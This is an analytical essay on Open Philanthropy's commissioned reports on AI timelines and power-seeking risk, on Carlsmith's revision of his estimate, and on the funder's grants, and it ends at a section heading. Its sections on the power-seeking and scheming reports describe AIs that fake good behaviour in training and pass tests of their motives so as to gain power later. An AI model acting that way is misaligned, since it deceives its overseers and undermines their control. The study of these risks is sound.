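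Carlsmith still had doubts about the argument for AI risk when he joined Open Philanthropy, however. He writes that his head accepted it but his gut did not, and that at the time he thought this might mean his head should be more sceptical. Before joining, he had hoped for a chance to work out what he thought about AI. His first published report for the funder was about the brain's computing power. Nothing in this history suggests that Open Philanthropy chose him because it knew what probability he would reach.

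In the power-seeking report, he also warned that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected" for being worried about it, and that he was too, since he had chosen to work on the subject at Open Philanthropy. He expected this to distort his thinking in ways he could not fully correct. He had tried to adjust his probabilities for it, but only "hazily", and a reader cannot tell by how much.

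Selection could mislead a funder even if every author is honest. Suppose the right estimate of a risk is 5%, and capable people who study it are equally likely to arrive at 1%, 5% or 9%. If those who arrive at 1% lose interest and take other jobs, the estimates of the people left to write reports will average 7%, which is too high.

The correction may not always be downward. When Carlsmith (2021) invited feedback on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter suggested that some people may be better at spotting a danger early, in which case those who enter the field first will be more accurate than everyone else. Choosing between these accounts would require knowing how good the worried people's judgement was, and they had no record of forecasts about comparable events.

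The main defence of hiring insiders is that few people would spend years on a question with no established method, no academic field and an uncertain answer unless they already thought it important. Karnofsky called this "a very hard area to hire for", and in the year after the large 2018 recruitment round he added only Davidson to the team. But money and time may have been scarcer than interest. Carlsmith says he often meets people in the AI world who wish they had the same freedom to get clear about their views. Most of them already care about AI, so a wider search among them would have eased the shortage of staff more than the shortage of outsiders.

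Hiring from this community did not fix the answer in advance either. *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, a forum post, describes a "very wide spread of views" on timelines, the difficulty of alignment and almost everything else, even among people in effective altruism who focus on AI risk. That makes it less likely that the authors merely repeated a shared view. It also means that a different insider might have produced a very different number, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single estimate.

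The other defence is that the authors published numbers that anyone could challenge, and people did. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, objected within two days of Carlsmith's announcement. He argued in the comments on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that a 5% risk estimate meant being about 95% confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident to him. He suspected that people in effective altruism often chose figures between 1% and 10% because higher ones would make them look like cranks, but said he didn't know whether this was true of Carlsmith. Carlsmith was open to the figure being too low, but replied that it might equally be too high, and that "strong selection effects" were at work among the safety researchers whose higher estimates Bensinger cited.

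The forum's readers gave the funder real scrutiny of the report, which it could not have got from a private memo, and outside reviewers later added more. But those readers were unusually interested in AI risk, and Bensinger complained that Carlsmith was not worried enough. Someone who found the whole subject fanciful was unlikely to read a long report about it to dispute the third premise.

Open Philanthropy could have addressed this by paying a critic to write a rival report, and Karnofsky's original plan allowed for work by contractors and grantees. Garfinkel would have been a natural choice. He knew the arguments well and thought they needed more rigorous testing, and Carlsmith thanks him for comments. But he worked at the institute where Carlsmith and Beckstead had worked, and he too wanted the field to expand.

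## What the reports concluded, set against the funder's earlier views

In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Cotra and Davidson later estimated the chance for the same year, so readers can check whether their estimates contradict his. He had given no number for the danger of misaligned AI, so comparing his view with Carlsmith's percentages takes more guesswork.

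### Cotra's forecast from the price of training

Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating when developers could afford to train it. Developers train a model by having it attempt a task repeatedly and adjusting it after each attempt, so the cost rises with the size of the model and the length of each attempt. Karnofsky describes how she estimated this cost in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his 2021 summary of her method. She took Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, assumed that a transformative model would be about ten times that size, and priced its training on tasks where a single attempt takes days, weeks or months of thought. In 2021 this would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. She then projected when cheaper hardware, more efficient software and budgets that could grow to $1 trillion or more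 would make the training affordable.

Cotra ran the calculation under several assumptions, which she called anchors. In the most demanding one, developers would have to repeat the work of natural selection, which would take about as many computations as all the animals in history performed combined. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, an explanation by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra spread 90% of her confidence across the anchors and kept the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

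Technical reviewers argued most about the length of the training tasks, and some thought Cotra had assumed tasks that were too long. A model that practises writing the next sentence of an essay may learn to write whole essays by repeating that step, and a million attempts at a sentence take far less computation than a million attempts at an essay. If scientific research breaks down into short steps in the same way, transformative AI becomes affordable much sooner.

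She estimated a chance of about 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050. Summaries of her report differ slightly. Karnofsky gives more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055, while Astral Codex Ten gives 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. All of these are consistent with Karnofsky's 2016 minimum. The method did not guarantee that result, since putting most of the weight on the evolution anchor would have given much later dates.

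### Davidson's forecast from the record of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, set aside almost everything people know about how AI works and asked what a reasonable person would predict from knowing only how long researchers had been trying, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded.

The traditional tool for such a question is Laplace's rule. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). Researchers began working on AI in 1956, so by 2020 they had failed for 64 years. The chance of failing for 16 more years is then

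65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of success by 2036. But the same rule puts the chance of success in the very first year at 50%, and nobody in 1956 had grounds for that much optimism.

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson reported "severe problems" with this calculation and replaced the rule with a more flexible one, in which the analyst chooses the chance of success in the first trial. If that chance is *p* and nothing else changes, the chance of success in the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*). With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, for example, the probability of success between 2020 and 2036 drops from 20% to about 4%.

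The analyst also decides what counts as a trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains that Davidson defined trials in three ways, by calendar years, by researchers' work, and by the computing power developers used. Research and computing power had both been growing quickly, so a large share of all the effort ever made would fall between 2020 and 2036, which raises the estimate. His central figure was 8% by 2036, and other inputs he considered plausible gave figures from 1% to 18%.

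One commenter on the forum version of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, called the method useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could give a probability. The commenter has a point about the starting number, which nobody can observe. Davidson chose it using common sense and comparisons with other kinds of technology, and he sometimes limited the inputs based on whether the resulting probability looked reasonable. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate for the same year could have influenced that judgement, since Davidson knew of it and mentioned it in a footnote. But Davidson's estimate was lower, which makes it less likely that he worked backwards from his employer's number.

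Davidson's 8% doesn't directly contradict Karnofsky's "at least 10%", because the two men were forecasting different things. *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI could transform the world before it met that standard. Davidson also meant his figure as a starting point, to be adjusted in light of other evidence. Moving from 8% to 10% takes only weak evidence, about 1.3 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't, while moving from 1% to 10% takes evidence 11 times as likely. The report therefore did more to answer people who thought the idea too far-fetched to consider than to establish Karnofsky's number.

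### Karnofsky's odds in 2021

Karnofsky published his own probabilities in *AI Timelines* in 2021, after reading the reports. The last row below gives those probabilities with the estimates available to him.

| Estimate | What it forecasts | By 2036 | Later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% | None given |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 15% | 50% by about 2050, almost 80% by 2100 |
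| Davidson, 2021 | AGI | 8% | 13% by 2060, 20% by 2100 |
| Survey of AI researchers, as Karnofsky summarised it | Human-level machine intelligence | About 20% | About 50% by 2060, 70% by 2100 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | More than 10% | About 50% by 2060, two-thirds by 2100 |

His figure for 2036 had barely changed, but repeating it after five of the original twenty years had passed amounted to a small increase. If a 10% chance is spread evenly over 2016 to 2036 and nothing happens by 2021, about 7.6% remains. However, "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" are both minimums, so his best guess could have risen or fallen considerably without making either statement false.

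The definitions had shifted too. In AXRP's 2021 podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI by a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Karnofsky's posts that year focused on AI that could automate nearly all the work of scientific and technological progress. Both are versions of his 2016 idea of a change as large as the industrial revolution, but a difference of a few percentage points between estimates that use different definitions may come from the wording.

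Karnofsky's estimates for 2060 and 2100 were new. In 2016 he had said only that the technology might well be more than a century away, and his 2021 odds still left a one-in-three chance that it would not arrive by 2100. The reports may have raised his long-range estimate, or they may have prompted him to write down one he already held. His new figures nearly match the survey's, although in 2016 he had thought such surveys provided little evidence.

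The evidence that Cotra's report influenced him is better. He called it the most informative forecast available and said his best guesses were similar to hers. He thought the arguments that her dates were too late were stronger than the arguments that they were too early, but he stayed close to her figures because he preferred to err on the conservative side in such estimates.

In hindsight his doubts were right. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review on *Astral Codex Ten*, credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but judges that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". By 2022 Cotra herself had raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35% and moved her median to 2040. If her report affected Karnofsky's 2021 odds, it may have kept them lower.

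Karnofsky said that, after going through the details in the reports, he believed "more strongly than before" that AI might make this the most important century in human history. He and some colleagues had suspected this for several years. They first tried to test the idea in conversations with AI researchers and economists, but could not state it precisely enough for anyone to refute. They then wrote the reports and paid outside experts to review them.

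This is close to a direct statement that the reports changed a leader's confidence. However, he made it in a series of posts in which he was trying to win the hypothesis wider credibility, and it concerns a much broader claim than the 2036 estimate. He gave no earlier probability for that claim, so any change in his confidence cannot be measured.

Karnofsky also read Davidson's result generously. The central estimate of 8% could have made him doubt his 10% minimum, but he took it as a sign that people "shouldn't be too surprised" if transformative AI came soon, because AI research had a short history and investment in it was growing fast. This was a fair reading, given how little information Davidson had allowed himself to use. But it makes the report a weak test of Karnofsky's view, because he could have accepted an estimate of 4% in much the same way. An estimate near 1%, the bottom of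 Davidson's range, would have been harder to reconcile with his view.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021, Carlsmith asked whether AI would be dangerous once it arrived. He argued that because power is useful for almost any goal, a capable AI that makes plans may try to gain power over people even if nobody gave it that aim. He contrasted such an AI, which would work against the people trying to control it, with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to stop people from removing it.

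In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith limited the argument to AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. In the final section, he gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

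| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
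| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's first probability, that developers will become able to build such systems by 2070, rests partly on Open Philanthropy's own studies of timelines, including Cotra's and Davidson's, so his final figure does too. The other five probabilities multiply to about 8%, which is the risk his numbers imply if developers do become able to build the systems by then.

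The third and fifth premises lower the overall probability most. Carlsmith found the third especially hard to judge. Developers select AI systems for how they behave on measurable tests, without directly controlling or understanding their goals, and he expected it to be very difficult to make a system that would not seek power under any conditions. But systems only need to behave safely in the situations they actually encounter. He thought training might remove many of the worst tendencies, and that testing would expose many of the remaining problems unless the AI hid them. Companies would also have reasons to avoid systems they did not trust, including regulation, legal liability and danger to themselves.

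On the fifth premise, he stressed that an AI could do $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and still be far from defeating humanity. To defeat humanity, it would need resources such as money, computers and control over factories or human workers, and people would be trying to stop it. People have sometimes pulled back from a technology after frightening accidents, as several countries did with nuclear power. He still thought a world in which AI had already done that much damage would be in serious trouble.

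Carlsmith's 5% is consistent with Karnofsky's 2016 impression that the chance of a catastrophic accident was not high, so a funder who held that view could have read the report as confirmation. The report also put a number on what had only been described in words, but the number was very unstable. It ranged from about 1% when Carlsmith combined his lowest plausible values for the premises to about 40% when he combined his highest. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind. A reader who began with "not high" would have learned much more about the structure of the problem than about the size of the risk.

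### Does multiplying premises make the risk look too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticised this way of estimating, which he calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". By splitting an argument into enough steps, a person can make almost any conclusion look unlikely. People rarely feel entitled to give a step a probability above 90%, and ten steps at 90% multiply to about 35%.

A bigger error arises when the premises tend to be true or false together. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of six premises has an 80% chance of being true if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each premise then has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying those six averages gives 1.6%. But nearly all the danger comes from the hard case, where the chance that all six are true is 0.8 to the sixth power, or 26%. Since the hard case is itself only 50% likely, the overall chance is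 about 13%, more than eight times the first answer.

Carlsmith's method is meant to prevent this mistake, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. He seems to have applied it in places, writing that the chance of very damaging failures "goes up a lot" once the second and third premises are granted. But it is hard to fully imagine a world in which several worrying things have already happened, and he acknowledged that he might have failed to do so.

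As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises. He put 65% on the systems being feasible, 35% on safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% on a catastrophe following, which again gives about 5%. He also restated the argument in terms of humanity being fine, in case the gloomy wording had affected his judgement. These checks would have revealed a large inconsistency, but they are weak evidence that 5% is right, because he had deliberately made the versions agree and was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He did not claim that they removed much of the bias.

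He fully accepted another part of the objection, that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises was false, for example if researchers built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. The product is therefore a minimum for the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, and he said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points to cover such cases.

Using fewer premises is also risky, because a person who guesses the final answer directly may forget how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also felt the whole story was "a very specific way things could go", and that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong. His low total reflects this general doubt as well as his view of each step.

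The number of steps probably matters less than the probabilities given to the middle premises. If someone raises the third, fourth and fifth premises to 60%, 80% and 60% and keeps the others the same, the result is about 14%, nearly three times Carlsmith's. None of those changes is extreme, so two people could read his report with equal care, agree with most of it, and disagree about whether the risk is above 10%.

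### The scheming report

In November 2023 Carlsmith examined whether an AI might deliberately hide its motives from the people training it, a possibility he had treated only briefly in 2021. *Scheming AIs* describes a "training gamer", an AI that understands how people are training it and aims for a high score. Some training gamers might want the score for its own sake, but a schemer wants it because doing well in training could help it or other AIs gain power later. Carlsmith expected careless human feedback to produce AIs that faked good behaviour in various ways, because it would reward them for doing so, but he thought many of them would not be schemers.

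The main argument for expecting schemers is that a wider range of goals would lead an AI to do well in training by scheming than by being honest. An honest AI does well only if it has a fairly specific goal, such as completing the task its trainers set or getting a high score. A schemer could have almost any goal that power would help it achieve, as long as playing along was a good way to gain power. Training might produce one of these goals by chance and then reinforce it. Because a schemer would behave well on tests of its motives, its makers might not notice.

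A large number of possible goals does not by itself make scheming likely, because training does not choose among goals at random. Carlsmith also gave reasons to worry less. Scheming might be a poor strategy, for instance if further training changed the AI's goals before it could act on them. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning about its long-term plan, which could slow it down or lower its score. Training might therefore favour AIs that pursue the task directly, and developers could deliberately strengthen that pressure.

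He concluded that scheming was "disturbingly plausible" and put its probability at about 25%. The estimate assumes that developers use ordinary machine-learning methods, without special precautions, to train AIs that have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. It is not the probability of catastrophe, since people might never build such systems that way, or might catch a schemer before it did serious harm.

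The funder's leaders had not published an estimate to compare with this number. Karnofsky had already changed how he wrote about the risk of takeover before the scheming report appeared, so the report cannot explain that change.

### From "not high" to between 10% and 90%

In a late 2022 post about his hopes for making advanced AI safe, Karnofsky said he did not have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. He also said he had little sense of how the hopes and difficulties would balance out. A few months later, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a blog post comparing people's estimates of AI risk, listed him at 50% "on a somewhat related question".

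His tone had clearly changed since 2016, and he now considered it a mistake to be confident either way. The size of the change is less certain. "Not high" could have meant 2% or 15%, and someone who privately thought 15% in 2016 could have agreed with the later statement without changing their mind.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is unlikely to be why Karnofsky's was above 10%. If Karnofsky had given weight to Carlsmith's figure, his own estimate should have moved towards 5%, wherever it started. For the report to have raised his estimate above 10%, he would have had to be persuaded by its arguments while rejecting its conclusion.

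The two men were answering slightly different questions. Carlsmith's figure included the chance that nobody would be able to build the relevant AI by 2070, while Karnofsky may have been assuming that someone would. Leaving out that first premise, and the sixth, which concerns whether a takeover would be a catastrophe, raises Carlsmith's estimate to 8.3%, still under 10%. His original judgements could reach the range Karnofsky found reasonable only if the period were extended beyond 2070, which Carlsmith said would increase the risk.

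The report could still have contributed if working through its six premises showed Karnofsky that his earlier impression depended on optimism he could not justify. Carlsmith encouraged readers to substitute their own probabilities, and modestly raising his for three of the premises is enough to reach 14%. Karnofsky does not appear to have published his own probabilities for the premises, so this explanation is a guess.

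Other work by the funder's staff points more directly towards Karnofsky's later view. Carlsmith had raised his own estimate above 10% by May 2022. That year Cotra published an essay on how AI might take over. As Open Philanthropy summarises it, she argued that a takeover was more likely than not if companies raced to train the most powerful systems they could, using the approach she considered most straightforward. Her conclusion depends on those assumptions, but it is much closer than a 5% estimate to Karnofsky's unwillingness to rule out high odds. Karnofsky was also watching AI improve over the same period, and could have changed his mind without any report.

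### What would have counted against the funder's priorities?

On timelines, an estimate well below 1% for the chance of transformative AI by 2036 would have most clearly contradicted Karnofsky's earlier view. He had been highly confident that a thorough investigation would not produce one. Cotra's method could in principle have done so. If computing power had been getting cheaper much more slowly, or if she had concluded that training required far more of it, a transformative model might have stayed unaffordable until the next century.

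To challenge the funder's earlier view on power-seeking, the report would have needed an estimate far below 5%. Even Carlsmith's lowest combination of values came to about 1%, which Berger had called reasonably high. But a sceptic could use the same argument to reach 0.1%, by assigning 10%, 20% and 10% to the third, fourth and fifth premises and keeping Carlsmith's values for the rest. Someone who trusted companies to test their systems and governments to react to early accidents might honestly choose those numbers. The funder's question could therefore have produced an unwelcome answer, though the author it chose was unlikely to reach one.

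Carlsmith's calculation left out misuse, so if it had produced an estimate of 0.1%, the sensible response would have been to move money from research on controlling AI's goals to work on misuse and government policy. A very low estimate for scheming would have mattered less. It would have weakened the case for research on detecting deception, but more ordinary failures of control would still have been a concern.

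Some alarming results would also have been awkward for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky reported in his review of 2020 that it had just welcomed a third class of AI Fellows, doctoral students who might need a decade or more to become leaders in their field. That investment was reasonable if transformative AI was likely to arrive around 2050, but it would have been hard to defend if Cotra's median estimate had been 2028.

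## The rise in the power-seeking estimate from 5% to above 10%

Carlsmith gave up his 5% estimate within a year. In a March 2022 lecture for Harvard's effective altruism group, he said he was now "at something above 10%". He posted the transcript on 7 May as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2022), and that month he added notes with the new figure to the abstract, introduction and final section of the power-seeking report. In a 2023 essay on how people should revise their beliefs about AI, he recalled realising "fairly quickly" after the report's release that 5% was too low.

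He replaced the 5% with a minimum and gave no new central estimate. In the lecture, he showed the six probabilities from April 2021 and said he had become more worried since, especially about premises two to five, which run from the incentives to build the systems to humanity's loss of power. He admitted that he had not "pinned down" new probabilities, and he gave none in his notes in the report.

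In March 2023 he announced an edited version, less than half as long, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023). He had prepared it for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press collection. *AI Probability Trees*, a forum summary of his argument, still lists the 2021 probabilities, with a warning that he "no longer fully endorses these".

The size of the rise is uncertain too. The 5% left out the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would have added for catastrophes outside his six premises. The "overall" probability in his 2022 notes presumably includes them. If so, his estimate went from 6% or 7% to above 10%, which could be an increase of only about a half, though he describes it as more than doubling.

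### How worried he expected to be

In the 2023 essay, Carlsmith explained what had been wrong with 5%. Given his 65% for the first premise, it implied a risk of only about 8% once developers could build the dangerous kind of system. He was in effect predicting that he would one day face machines better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion, and feel about 92% confident that humanity would avoid catastrophe. When he imagined that moment, he expected to be much more frightened. If the 65% is unchanged, his new figure implies a risk of at least

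10% ÷ 65% = 15.4%

Expecting earlier arrival cannot explain the whole change, because even certainty about the first premise would have raised the total only to about 8%. He must also have come to think that people were more likely to build such systems, or that the systems would be more dangerous. Modest increases in several of the later probabilities would have been enough to explain the rest.

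Over several weeks, he had repeatedly surveyed himself on the original numbers to see how much his answers varied. He also asked himself whether he would rather win $10,000 if a premise was true or if he drew a red ball from an urn that was 70% red balls. Such exercises help a person put a number on how likely a claim feels now, but they don't show whether that feeling will last once the claim comes true.

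The new argument treats expected fear as a sign of real danger, which is debatable. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith discusses this objection and considers it a judgement call. He trusts his future self more because his future self will have seen the systems. He had also noticed that developments he had predicted in the abstract still surprised him when they happened, which suggested that his calm came partly from a lack of imagination.

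Still, Carlsmith learned nothing new about AI by imagining his own alarm. A reader who trusts his analysis from a distance more than his reactions up close could follow his reasoning and keep the 5% estimate.

### When people should expect their estimates to rise

The rule that possible future estimates should average out to the present one also limits the chance a person should give to a large rise. Suppose someone's estimate is 5%, and they see a 60% chance that it will be 10% next year. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be 6%, so 5% is already too low. In general, the chance that an estimate will grow to *x* times its present size should be no more than 1/*x*, which is at most 50% for doubling and 10% for rising tenfold.

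The 50% limit is generous, because it applies only if the estimate would otherwise fall to zero. If Carlsmith had expected in April 2021 to end up at either 10% or 4%, his 5% would have been consistent with only a one-in-six chance of reaching 10%:

(1/6 × 10%) + (5/6 × 4%) = 5%

An estimate can double once even when the reasoning behind it was sound, since things with a one-in-six chance happen often. But Carlsmith suspects that he made the mistake of ignoring a rise he could have foreseen.

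He uses a bet to show why this kind of inconsistency matters. Someone thinks the chance of doom will be 20% if a frighteningly capable AI model appears. They therefore agree that, if it does appear, they will charge $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs. When the model appears, they panic and raise their estimate to 50%, so they have to sell for $30 a ticket they now value at $50.

A person may still reasonably expect their estimate to go up if a less likely but larger fall balances the rise. Carlsmith takes an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which passengers are travelling down a river by boat. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so after one mile. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate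 will rise to 10%. If they do see one, it will fall to zero.

Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive but unlikely to cause a catastrophe is in a similar position. Carlsmith could expect, based on his 2021 numbers, that his estimate would rise from 5% to about 8% as it became clear that the systems were coming, and fall later if they proved safe. Those numbers gave him no reason to expect it to pass 10% unless he also learned that the systems were more dangerous than he had thought.

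Carlsmith does not want anyone to defend a bad estimate for the sake of consistency, including David Thorstad, a philosopher who reviewed his report and put the risk at 0.00002%. With an estimate that low, Thorstad should be at least 99.99% sure that he will never see evidence that raises it above 0.2%. But if he became convinced that the risk was 20%, Carlsmith would want him to say so at once, even though his old estimate implied that such a change was nearly impossible.

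### New evidence, a correction or other people's views?

Carlsmith seems to have received little new evidence about AI between April 2021 and March 2022. The systems he later said made the danger feel real, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, came out after the lecture.

Carlsmith had also said in advance what would raise his estimate. When Bensinger asked him in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he gave two examples of outside evidence: a much higher figure agreed on by a body of experts as well established as climate scientists, or one given by people with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead. Neither had appeared by the following March. He also said he would worry more if the reasons for optimism in his report came to seem weaker. His later remark about premises two to five fits that, but he could have reached that opinion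 just by thinking longer.

The COVID-19 pandemic may have contributed to the rise. After the Harvard lecture, he told a questioner that people working to prevent the next pandemic were disappointed by how little governments had done in response to this one. He worried that early accidents with AI might also fail to provoke an adequate response, which would make the fourth and fifth premises more likely. But he did not give this as a reason for his higher estimate, and the pandemic was already a year old when he published the 5% estimate.

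His own explanations suggest he was correcting an earlier mistake. In the 2023 essay, he asked whether he had received enough worrying evidence to justify the increase. He answered "Maybe", then raised the simpler possibility that he had just been wrong. He wrote this after a run of impressive AI releases had made him more afraid, which could have affected his memory.

In the 2022 lecture, closer to the revision, he mentioned a different problem, which was that using six premises might have pushed the overall estimate down. He had tried to check for this bias in the report, but by 2022 he seems to have been less confident that he had avoided it.

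Working on the report may also have drawn his attention to reasons for optimism. In 2021 another commenter asked where the investigation had changed his mind, and three of the four shifts he listed were mostly reassuring. He had come to think that many uses of AI might not need systems that plan and pursue goals, that developers might not need to get a system's goals exactly right, and that competition between companies does not always ruin safety, as the pharmaceutical industry shows. An author who spends months finding exceptions to a frightening argument may arrive at a low estimate, then find that it does not match his overall judgement.

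Other people encouraged Carlsmith to raise his estimate. In the same comments, Bensinger predicted that more than 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at any time, not just by 2070, above 10%. Carlsmith doubted this and said he would like to see more public data. Bensinger published a survey that June, and a commenter summarised the researchers' estimates as about 30%.

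In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI also called 5% "much too low". Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies AI forecasting, put the risk at 65%. Carlsmith later thanked Kokotajlo for pointing out some of the problems described in the 2023 essay.

But when Carlsmith published *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) that December, seven of the ten people who had reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy put the risk below his estimate of 5%. The reviewers' median estimate was 2%, but the mean was about 16% because Kokotajlo and Soares gave such high numbers. Rohin Shah, a researcher who had commented on an earlier stage of the project, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% from the same premises and would now say about 4%.

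Carlsmith told the Harvard audience that he was "disturbed" by the amount of disagreement and was "hazily" taking it into account. If he had simply moved towards the typical reviewer, his estimate would have fallen. He most likely found the case for a higher number more persuasive on reflection, partly through the influence of the people who had been making it.

### What a doubled risk could change for a funder

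Doubling a risk estimate may make no difference to a funder that uses it only to decide whether the risk is large enough to work on and how it ranks against others. Suppose a funder supports work on any threat with at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and ranks those threats by size. It puts AI at 5%, engineered pandemics at 2% and asteroids far below 1%. If its estimate for AI rises to 10%, the same threats qualify, in the same order.

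The revision would affect this funder's ranking only if another threat stood between 5% and 10%. It could also matter if the funder had seriously doubted that AI passed the 1% test. Carlsmith's range left some room for that doubt. Its low end is about 1% in the later text of his report, but it was 0.1% when he described it to Bensinger in 2021. A funder that took the 0.1% seriously could have learned something useful from his greater worry, even though his central estimate had always been above 1%.

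Bensinger had already complained about how such thresholds affect what people publish. He thought Karnofsky's "at least 10%" for transformative AI was easy to defend and enough to justify what Open Philanthropy wanted to do, but left readers without Karnofsky's actual estimate. Carlsmith's "above 10%" has the same drawback, since it could mean 11% or 35%. A funder that needed only 1% would have no reason to ask for a more precise figure.

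The increase matters more if spending depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a funder has $70 million a year for AI and pandemics, thinks money is equally useful against both, and divides it in proportion to the two risks. If it estimates the AI risk at 5% and the pandemic risk at 2%, it spends $50 million on AI and $20 million on pandemics. If the AI estimate doubles to 10%, the split becomes about $58 million and $12 million, so AI spending rises by only 17%, and all of that increase comes from the pandemic budget.

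A funder with money in reserve could instead budget $10 million for each percentage point of risk. AI spending would then double to $100 million, while pandemic spending would stay at $20 million. Open Philanthropy had a large reserve, but only its grants can show whether it responded this way.

A funder would also want to know which premises had changed. If Carlsmith had raised only the third premise, from 40% to 80%, his total would have doubled because he thought safe systems were much harder to build. That would strengthen the case for technical research. Raising only the fifth from 40% to 80% would also have doubled the total, but the reason would be that he thought people were less able to stop a failure from spreading. Government policy and emergency planning would then deserve more money.

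The May 2022 notes do not distinguish between these cases. Carlsmith may have told his colleagues more in private, but the published change was little help to a grantmaker choosing between projects.

### How much did the 5% matter?

A sceptic could conclude that the original number mattered little. Carlsmith roughly doubled it, yet kept the report's argument and its conclusion that the risk was "disturbingly substantive". He ended the Harvard lecture by setting the specific numbers aside and calling AI the most serious issue facing humanity. If 5% and 10% both support that conclusion, 3% might have done so too. The calculation would then have helped readers see where they disagreed with him, which was one of his stated aims, but done little to determine what anyone should fund.

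The revision is also good evidence that Carlsmith was open to correction. Critics had publicly told him that 5% was too low, and within about a year he raised the estimate to above 10% in the report's abstract, where any reader would see it. If he had wanted only to support Karnofsky's 2016 impression that the risk was "not high", he could have left the estimate at 5%.

Both conclusions can be true, since an author can try to get a number right even if it matters little to a decision. But raising the estimate tested Carlsmith's openness less than lowering it would have. A higher estimate strengthened the case for a programme that his employer, Open Philanthropy, already had, and many of his colleagues and friends were already worried about AI. Two of the reviewers, Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner, had put the risk at 0.5% or less. If Carlsmith had come to agree with them and published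 that view just as prominently, it would have been much stronger evidence that Open Philanthropy's researchers could tell it something it did not want to hear.

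## Grants before and after the reports

If Carlsmith's greater worry had persuaded Open Philanthropy to spend more, its AI grants should have grown faster after May 2022 than before. The same test applies to Cotra's forecast of September 2020 and the power-seeking report of April 2021. AI spending did not jump until 2025, and by then the funder had several other reasons to spend more. It had also made some of its largest commitments to AI before any of the reports existed.

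### The grants that came first

Open Philanthropy's database lists a 2015 grant of about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute, which added to Musk's funding for the research competition. MIRI, which Karnofsky had sharply criticised in 2012, received $500,000 in 2016 and a three-year grant of $3.75 million in 2017.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised a much larger sum, $30 million over three years, to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the field's donors, cites an estimate that all spending on AI safety that year came to about $9 million, less than the grant's average of $10 million a year.

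In January 2019, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown. Carlsmith was just joining the staff, and Cotra started her forecast four months later. By the end of 2020, according to its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, the governance programme was also paying for scholarships, advice on careers in AI policy, and training for governments.

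The reports came too late to be the reason Open Philanthropy made AI a priority. The early grants are weaker evidence of what its leaders thought about AI seeking power, because a policy centre in Washington is useful if governments misuse AI or race each other to build it, even if no AI ever resists human control.

### What the totals count

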